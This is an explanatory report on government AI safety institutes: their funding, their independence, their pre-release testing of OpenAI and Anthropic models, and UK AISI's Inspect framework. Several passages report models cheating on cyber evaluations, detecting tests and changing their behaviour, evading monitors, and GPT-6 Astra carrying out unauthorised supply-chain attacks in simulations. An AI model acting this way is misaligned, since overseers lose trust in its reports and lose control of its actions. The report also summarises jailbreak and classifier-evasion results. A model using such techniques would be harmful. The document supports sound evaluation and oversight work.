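# Government AI safety institutes: how they shape AI evaluation, how independent they are, and what influence they have on AI companies

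## What government AI institutes are and what makes a test independent

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have followed in some form. The institutes often test models before the public can use them. This gives officials an early look at the most capable systems without a licensing regime, but in nearly every country an institute can test a model only if the developer, the company that trained it, agrees.

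### Origins

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the permanent body in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as the world's first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety and said it had a team of two dozen researchers. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a staff note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. People in the field call it UK AISI under either name.

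The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISI is still the clearer name because most of the center's record predates that change.

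Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France modelled their institutes on the British one. In 2024 those five countries, Britain, the United States, the EU, Kenya and Australia launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created institutes too, according to Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Members did not need a working institute to join the network. Australia, for example, created its institute a year after joining.

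The institutes differ greatly in size. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute's "About" page, and the American ones from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Many of the details for the other bodies come from an unsigned briefing, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, and are less reliable. For example, the briefing lists Korea's budget as 10 to 20 million won a year, which is less than one researcher's salary. Dashes mark missing figures.

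| Institute | Founded | Host | Staff | Budget | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 100+ technical staff | £66m a year | None |
| CAISI (US) | 2023 | NIST, Commerce Department | — | $10m appropriation; about $15m in all for fiscal 2026 | None |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | — | — | Binding, under the EU's AI Act |
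| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | — | None |
| Singapore | May 2024; began as the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022 | Nanyang Technological University, with the state media and technology regulator | — | S$10m a year | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | 30+ | — | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry, with the research body CIFAR | — | C$50m over five years | None |
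| France | January 2025 | A network of state bodies, among them the measurement laboratory LNE | — | — | None |
| Australia | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | — | — | None |

The American institute, CAISI, has a surprisingly small budget given that the leading AI developers are in the United States. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of what Britain spends. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises the total to roughly $15 million. IFP estimates that doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI would cost at least $84 million a year. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. CAISI's legal footing is also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee did not advance a bill to write the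 centre into law and authorise its funding until June 2026.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. *AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations* (James, 2024) lists the methods that UK AISI started with, including automated question sets, red-teaming (attacking a system as an adversary would), studies of how much a model helps a human with a task, and tests of AI agents that act on their own. To interpret a result, readers need to know which property the testers were trying to measure.

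Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to perform. UK AISI has models attempt multi-step simulated cyberattacks, and in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one. A capability score depends on the tester's effort. When UK AISI researchers raised the limit on how much computing an agent could use, its measured capability changed. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model failed under that setup, and a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

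Other tests measure tendency, or what a model does when it has a choice. UK AISI has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. These results are harder to trust because a model may notice that it is being tested. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) treats this as a basic problem for oversight, since recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it. He argues that full access to a model's inner workings does not solve the problem.

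A third property is the strength of a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop the model from helping with harm. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated attack that generates "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests.

One test can cover more than one of these properties. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, which it developed with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models were generally right about half the time and the best about 67% of the time, which is a capability result. The researchers also looked at whether a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous and what it did next,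 which was usually to answer anyway. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often where they saw high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship, a problem a developer could fix without making its model worse at chemistry.

These tests do not certify that a system is safe. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI intended its tests as early warnings and did not aim to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises the institute's December 2025 review of two years of testing in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and human influence. The UK government cautioned that the review covered what systems can do in controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk.

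### How much of the model a tester sees

If a tester asks a model for help with a nerve agent and the model refuses, the tester cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the information or was trained to withhold it. Much of the argument over access is about cases like this.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. As the paper defines it, black-box access can include a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, and the option to switch off the filters around it. The helpful-only version is what a tester most needs for the nerve-agent question. A tester can therefore work with safeguards removed without being able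 to see the model's internal workings.

Grey-box access gives the tester a partial view inside the model. The tester might see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, and use them to estimate how often a rare dangerous answer would appear. A black-box tester would have to sample many times and might still miss it. Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. White-box access is full access, which lets the tester read and alter the model's internal activity and choose what further training optimises for. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that testing by inputs and outputs had missed.

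Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a helpful-only model could help a malicious tester carry out a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, work on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements, all of which have precedents in other industries. They concede that some of the more ambitious privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for very large computations.

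Besides deep access to a model, testers need background information and time. They often have to take the information on trust. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but did not share those results. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a London company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Two reports that mention "pre-release testing" may therefore describe very different work, which is partly why RUSI's *Developing a Framework for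 Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for everyone to adopt the same black-, grey- and white-box vocabulary.

### Regulators, company teams and private evaluators

A regulator can act on what it finds. Rost uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that someone be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI, since it reviews them before sale and can recall them or withdraw their authorisation. UK AISI can observe and can discuss what it sees with the developer, but it cannot impose consequences. The company decides whether to release a model.

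In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but objected that UK AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action. *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The law firm TLT (2026) noted in August that Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister had drawn more attention to possible regulation if voluntary measures fall short. Among the institutes, only the EU AI Office already has binding powers.

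The British tests serve a purpose even though UK AISI lacks legal power. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It reports these gaps to the developer, and a researcher there described companies trying to fix the problem and reporting back.

A developer's own safety team can see inside a model far better than outsiders can, but its employer wants to launch the product and controls what outsiders learn. Charnock and colleagues note that some developers have reported only results obtained with safeguards on, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone breaks them. Granados Hernández points out that a government institute can draw on national-security information that developers do not have. Like the institutes, private evaluators such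 as METR and Apollo Research are separate from the developer, and some have deeper expertise in their specialty. Private and government testing can overlap. For example, a company wrote the DualChem test and a government centre helped to shape it.

### What makes a test independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out three necessary conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They must have the practical ability to run the tests and repeat them. Their institution must also last long enough to keep testing as new models appear. An evaluator outside the developer can meet one of these conditions and still fail another. For example, it might be free to publish its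 findings but depend on computing credits that will soon run out.

Adan and colleagues based this definition on existing standards for third-party evaluation and on research into AI auditing. They then used it to examine twelve African evaluation projects and the published joint tests of the international network. Researchers in the African community Masakhane designed their own benchmark but ran it through commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI, and Adan and colleagues rate their independence as partial. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for its own computing, and they rate its independence as high. Across the cases, control over a test's design never brought more than partial independence unless the evaluators also controlled the resources behind it. With so few projects, this is only a pattern, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that it follows partly from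 their definitions. The comparison still points to a particular difficulty for the institutes, which is that a grant can pay for computing but not for access to an unreleased model.

UK AISI has long-term funding commitments and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so it looks strong on continuity and on the practical means to run tests. But Adan and colleagues count a resource as fully the evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will. Pre-release access to models doesn't meet that standard when it depends on the developer's consent. Even if the developer makes no threats, an institute that hopes to get access to the next model has a reason to be careful about how it describes the current one.

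An institute also depends on its own government. Ministers and officials set its budget and appoint its leaders, and they may have views on which findings it should publish. In autumn 2026, after CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the White House asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics worry that the centre's findings could be muted in deference to the industry, which would mean that developers were influencing the centre through the government. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

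Both ties can run through one person. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and once led the governance team at OpenAI. That is no evidence of a distorted result, and Granados Hernández credits recruits from leading labs with helping to win the companies' trust. It does mean that an organisation chart will not settle whether a test was independent. Four questions about the test itself get further:

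1. Who grants access? This includes how deep the access goes and how many days it lasts, as well as whether anyone can insist on it if the developer says no.
2. Who chooses the tests? For DualChem the government picked chemistry, and Scale kept the questions private so that models could not have seen them in training. A developer that picked the subject could steer testers away from its weak points.
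3. Who decides what the public can read? UK AISI publishes selected results and withholds proprietary or security-sensitive details. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of a broken safeguard is also a set of instructions, but outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible omission from a convenient one.
4. What must the developer do with the result? In Britain the law requires nothing. This question is about influence, because an evaluator could satisfy every condition of independence and still watch the model go on sale unchanged.

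## Pre-release tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models by the British and American institutes

### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which later became CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and US AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

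*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding that are not legally binding, so either company could stop sharing its models without breaking the law. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones.

UK AISI began testing models before release earlier than the American institute, by February 2024, and in April the two agreed to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. After August both institutes could get unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their first joint test covered an Anthropic model released in October 2024, and the second covered an OpenAI model released in December.

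### Two joint tests in late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it beforehand during a "limited period of access", but did not publish how long that was. As a rough guide, UK AISI wrote that same month that a round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and write-up, while full red-teaming by experts could take several weeks. It also named tight pre-release deadlines as a key challenge.

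Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed their methods and how to interpret the results. Staff first tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for problems in the set-up that limited its performance, and fixed them before running the full tests. These covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tests on the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

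OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had tested an early version, again for an unstated period. That version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public model, and this time the institutes did not test safeguards. The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their agent software so that o1 could recover from these errors, but some problems remained after the first round of tests, and they ran everything again. They added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models.

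The table gives the main scores from both tests. The hacking score is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. In the machine-learning tasks, 0% means no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% means a result equal to the best human entry.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
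| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Nine machine-learning tasks | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

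In the hacking challenges, an agent must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The American set came from public competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges and kept 32 private. Experts graded each British challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. An apprentice-level task suits somebody with one to three years of professional experience.

Neither model showed much hacking ability in these tests. In the first test, every model failed three British tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above, and the upgraded Claude and the best comparison model were only one challenge apart on the American set of 40. The upgraded Claude could not finish one apprentice-level task even after UK AISI staff gave it the right strategy and some starting code. o1 did better on the American set, solving 18 of the 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other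 model had solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed o1's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

Small differences in the table mean little. On the same nine machine-learning tasks, the upgraded Claude scored 57% in the first test and no more than 49% in the second, after US AISI had changed the limits on how long an agent could work and how many attempts it got. The institutes also published two figures for o1 on the apprentice-level challenges, 46% in their summary and 36% in their detailed results. The lower figure does not correspond to any whole number of the 13 tasks they counted at that level. Both institutes had new teams working to a deadline, and UK AISI disclosed that in the Claude test its staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures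 by the model.

Only US AISI published biology results. It gave the upgraded Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and compared its answers with those of PhD-level experts. The model did worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences once it could use analysis software. OpenAI's o1 did worse than the experts on everything except tables, although it matched them on cloning when testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries.

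US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce an answer instead of picking one. o1's scores mostly fell, partly because many of its answers were off by one. The multiple-choice format had evidently helped the models somewhat. The institute said it was still unsure what o1's biological abilities meant for real-world risk, since nobody had yet run the laboratory studies that would show whether a model helps people do biological work.

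Anthropic's worst results were in the safeguard tests. US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks to get the upgraded Claude to comply with most harmful requests in every category tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had tuned on the June version of the model. With one attempt per request, the attack got answers to 98.7% of a public set of harmful requests from the June version and 77.8% from the upgraded version. With five attempts, the figure for the upgraded version rose to 97.8%. In a separate set of tasks, where the model acted as an agent with tools, a simple attack raised the share of harmful tasks it complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, which it said was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

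Anthropic had the initial findings before launch and went ahead with the release. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts. The institutes published their Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the launch, and their o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI launched that model. Both times they told readers not to treat the findings as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit to release. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, thought the biology and safeguard results for Claude revealed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety.

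The decision to release can reasonably be defended, because weak safeguards matter less when the model can do little damage, and in 2024 the hacking scores were modest. But neither institute could say how much damage a better-equipped user might do with these models. UK AISI stated that it had not had time to find the limits of o1's abilities. Both institutes had used a simple agent design and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

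### Attacking and repairing safeguards in 2025

By 2025 the institutes had moved from testing a model shortly before launch to repeatedly attacking its safeguards while the company fixed them. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and visit websites on a person's behalf, then attacked the released version in July 2025. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one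 business day.

The second project began in May 2025, when UK AISI started testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to do biological harm. OpenAI gave the British team much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for dangerous use
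- the option to have some protections switched off, so that testers could examine the others one at a time.

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed fault reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to further train the classifiers that flag dangerous content. UK AISI also found configuration faults that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. OpenAI did not publish how long these fixes took.

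The deep access makes the number of faults harder to interpret. A real attacker could not read the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI would ban an account that kept setting off alarms. OpenAI had turned off such bans for UK AISI, and wrote that some of the faults would have been much harder to find without this help. UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding an attack that got past all of them now took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

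Anthropic's account is less precise. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company described how both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave no number of faults and no repair times. It did list the kinds of weakness that the government testers found, before and after release:

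- Hidden instructions could mislead the early classifiers. Anthropic patched these faults.
- A universal jailbreak evaded the standard detection methods. Anthropic decided against patching this one attack and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.
- Testers could disguise harmful requests by encoding them. Anthropic improved its detection systems in response.
- Other disguises, which testers had designed for Anthropic's particular defences, also produced universal jailbreaks. The company made targeted changes to its filters.
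- An automated system that the testers built turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published.

As at OpenAI, the testers had far more access and information than an outsider would. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with documents on how its safeguards fitted together and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the scores that the classifiers assigned to their attempts, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to succeeding. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

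Both companies concluded that long-running work finds more than a single test before launch does. This seems right, because in the 2024 tests the institutes found that a safeguard failed but had no second round in which to check a repair.

### Testing and publication in 2026

The models had become much better at hacking by 2026. In late 2024, no model that UK AISI tested had solved even half of its apprentice-level challenges. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks in a newer British set of 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had tested a little earlier, scored 68.6%. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in at a company in two of ten attempts, an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model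 completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

A broken safeguard is therefore more serious than it was when Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, in its published summaries of the GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview tests, UK AISI describes what the models can do but makes no recommendation about release. CAISI has published much less about individual American models. Anthropic lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models.

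UK AISI also tests systems other than the models themselves and works with companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 its staff described attacking the monitoring systems that leading developers use internally. In December 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, which it presented as an expansion of their existing work together. A research agreement does not commit a company to submit each new model for testing. The institute's May 2026 partnership with Microsoft is closer to such a commitment, since it covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards, as well as research on how society can cope with AI's risks.

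The case of GPT-6 Astra shows that UK AISI will publish an unfavourable finding about a company that cooperates with it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. OpenAI had said that it would work with relevant government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. On 3 September, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document in which a developer sets out the tests and known risks of a new model.

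OpenAI's own assessment of Astra was fairly positive. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also disclosed some unwelcome results, including that models of this class could evade its monitors when testers told them to try. On 9 September, it revised the system card to explain that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model would be reliable outside those tests.

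Then, on 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without authorisation in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because a newer model may break fewer rules overall than an older one and still break a serious rule more often. But anyone who read only the company's overall comparison would have had a better impression of Astra than the British result supports.

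The Astra report is limited evidence of independence because UK AISI published it 25 days after the system card. The public finding came too late to affect the launch, whatever the institute may have told OpenAI in private. A critical report before launch would harm a developer more and put the institute's future access at greater risk.

### Would the companies have fixed the faults anyway?

Most of what the public knows about the 2025 fixes comes from the companies that made them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the OpenAI and Anthropic posts for details. NIST cited the same two posts when it credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. The government statements therefore do little to verify the companies' accounts.

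The companies have reasons to credit the institutes generously. Praising voluntary testing has little downside for them, pleases two governments, and helps the case that testing need not become compulsory. The institutes also need results to show their funders. These incentives don't make the accounts false, and both accounts contain details that are mildly embarrassing to the companies. But to show influence, the institutes need evidence that a fault would have gone unfixed, or been fixed later, without them.

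The two ChatGPT Agent flaws come closest. OpenAI had already released the product, so its own checks had missed them. CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and discovered otherwise only after further work. A less persistent tester might well have given up. Someone else could have found the flaws eventually, but OpenAI is unlikely to have fixed them that week without CAISI's report.

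The value of UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, where it found a dozen or so faults, is harder to judge. OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours into three campaigns of safeguard testing and used other outside testers. How much UK AISI added depends on how many of the same faults the other testing found, which OpenAI did not publish.

Anthropic's redesign looks like a bigger effect, since a company does not lightly rebuild a system it has just deployed. Anthropic attributes the decision to the government testers' discovery. Outsiders cannot check whether its engineers were already planning something similar, and the company published no measurements from before and after the change.

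Companies and institutes could produce better evidence without much difficulty. A company could publish a dated log of faults that records who found each one first and when it was fixed, without revealing how the attacks work. Faults that a company decided not to fix would be especially informative, but neither account identifies any. An institute could also rerun old attacks on each new version of a model, as UK AISI did with the upgraded Claude in 2024. The success rate on a single attempt had fallen by about 21 percentage points, but attacks still succeeded on nearly every request within five attempts.

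The best-supported conclusion is that the institutes have made some products safer, but there is no public evidence so far that they have stopped or postponed a release. Neither company described a launch that an institute's finding had delayed. OpenAI chose not to tie UK AISI's biological testing to any one launch, and the testing continued as it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. With Astra, OpenAI did pause some internal activities, but because those activities did not yet meet its own strengthened security requirements.

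### Untested models and the promises in company frameworks

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. The institute therefore could not test the model while Anthropic could still change its safeguards before launch.

For many other models, the public cannot tell whether a government test took place. No title or summary on UK AISI's list of publications names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. The institute may still have tested one, because it publishes only some of its results, and several of its studies cover a group of models that the summaries do not name. A missing report might mean that the developer refused, that the institute never asked, or that the result is confidential.

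The companies' written policies offer little reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, examined the safety frameworks in which 12 developers set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. It scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

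Several of the criteria concern outside testing:

- **Repeating capability tests.** Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting third parties replicate their evaluations, and no other company did better. OpenAI promises this kind of testing only where it deems it warranted.
- **Designing the tests.** No company scored above 25% for having outsiders check its evaluation methods or contribute to them.
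- **Repeating safeguard tests.** Anthropic scored 50% because it committed to sharing evaluation materials publicly. OpenAI scored 25%. It said that it would work with third parties if it considered this necessary and if high-quality testing was available. The other ten companies scored 10% or less.
- **Publishing the findings.** All 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

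These scores rate written commitments and involve some judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company actually does. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave UK AISI months of deep access that its framework did not require. The low scores still matter because OpenAI could end that access without breaking its own policy.

The wording could also have legal consequences. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. A clause that leaves outside testing to the company's judgement would be hard to enforce under any definition, since the company could say that it had not considered a test necessary.

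## Inspect and the test methods of the UK institute

UK AISI has no power to dictate how other evaluators test models. It influences them mainly by giving away tools and publishing its methods, which they adopt to save work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill. But other evaluators can keep using the institute's software whatever OpenAI or Anthropic decides.

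### How Inspect works

Inspect is a free software framework for building and running tests of language models. UK AISI released it in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) credits the licence with making it much easier for outsiders to use and contribute to the framework. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped Inspect would become a "building block" for other institutes, research organisations and universities, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

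The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* divides a test into three parts:

- The dataset is a table of tasks. Each row has an input, which is the question or instruction for the model, and a target, which is the right answer or some guidance on how to mark it.
- The solver is the procedure that gets the model from the input to an answer. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. A more complicated one turns the model into an agent that can plan, use tools and remember earlier steps.
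- The scorer compares the answer with the target. It may look for matching text or have a language model do the marking.

Tests of agents also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model's commands run. Without one, code that a model writes during a hacking test could damage the tester's systems. How well a sandbox protects those systems depends on its settings. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access after an incident in summer 2026.

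The documentation includes a small example that uses the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can tell when someone else holds a false belief. In one row of the dataset, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target answer is "pantry".

The example chains three solvers. The first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the question to the model, and the third has the model criticise its own answer and improve it. The model might write a short paragraph about why Hannah will go to the pantry. A scorer that accepted only the word "pantry" would mark this wrong, so the example has a language model judge whether the answer agrees with the target. Inspect then saves a log of the run. The tester can try the same test on another company's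 model by changing one setting. The test needs no sandbox because the model only writes text.

The resulting score depends on the test setup as well as the model. The same model may get more questions wrong if the tester removes the self-criticism step. The framework also can't guarantee that a test measures what its name suggests. A model could answer the question about Hannah without any grasp of false beliefs, because Hannah moved the sweater herself and knows where it is. A good dataset needs questions about people like Noah, who would look in the wrong place.

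### Who uses it

The best evidence of Inspect's influence is that Apollo Research replaced its own framework with it. Apollo switched after a three-month trial and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. According to UK AISI, Apollo said it would have needed months to build some of Inspect's features, including secure sandboxes for agents. METR has built its own cloud testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to the project.

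UK AISI chose those examples for its own announcement in June 2026, so they are likely to be favourable. The evidence that CAISI uses Inspect is stronger because it comes from the American side. In December 2025, NIST described Inspect as the framework CAISI uses to run evaluations. CAISI had also used it to build a system for catching models that cheat. Three AI reviewers compare the record of each attempt with a list of known ways to cheat on that test, and each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI's published results include cases with an average score of at least 5. UK AISI said that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but did not name them.

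By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI said Inspect's users included companies but named no AI developer. Its account is therefore much better evidence of Inspect's influence on outside evaluators than on developers' own testing.

Evaluators who use the same framework don't have to follow the same standards. Two teams can both report results from Inspect but choose different questions, solvers and time limits. If their results differ, the shared framework makes it easier to find out why, because one team can rerun the other's code. However, a fault in the framework could affect many evaluators at once.

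UK AISI has since published its Engineering Playbook, released on 18 June 2026, which explains how to isolate dangerous tests, control and audit researchers' use of commercial models, and run the largest openly available models on a supercomputer. The institute wrote that teams usually build such infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. It presented the playbook to other members of the international network in Seoul that July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). New institutes have the most to gain from the playbook, and those that follow it will probably also adopt some of UK AISI's habits.

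### Reading what an agent did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) most often reports the share of attempts in which an agent succeeded. This success rate alone can mislead, because an agent that failed due to a software bug gets the same score as one that didn't know what to do. AISI notes that a refusal can also hide an ability. Its testing also produces thousands of transcripts, which record the agent's instructions, comments and use of tools. Each is equivalent to dozens of pages, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

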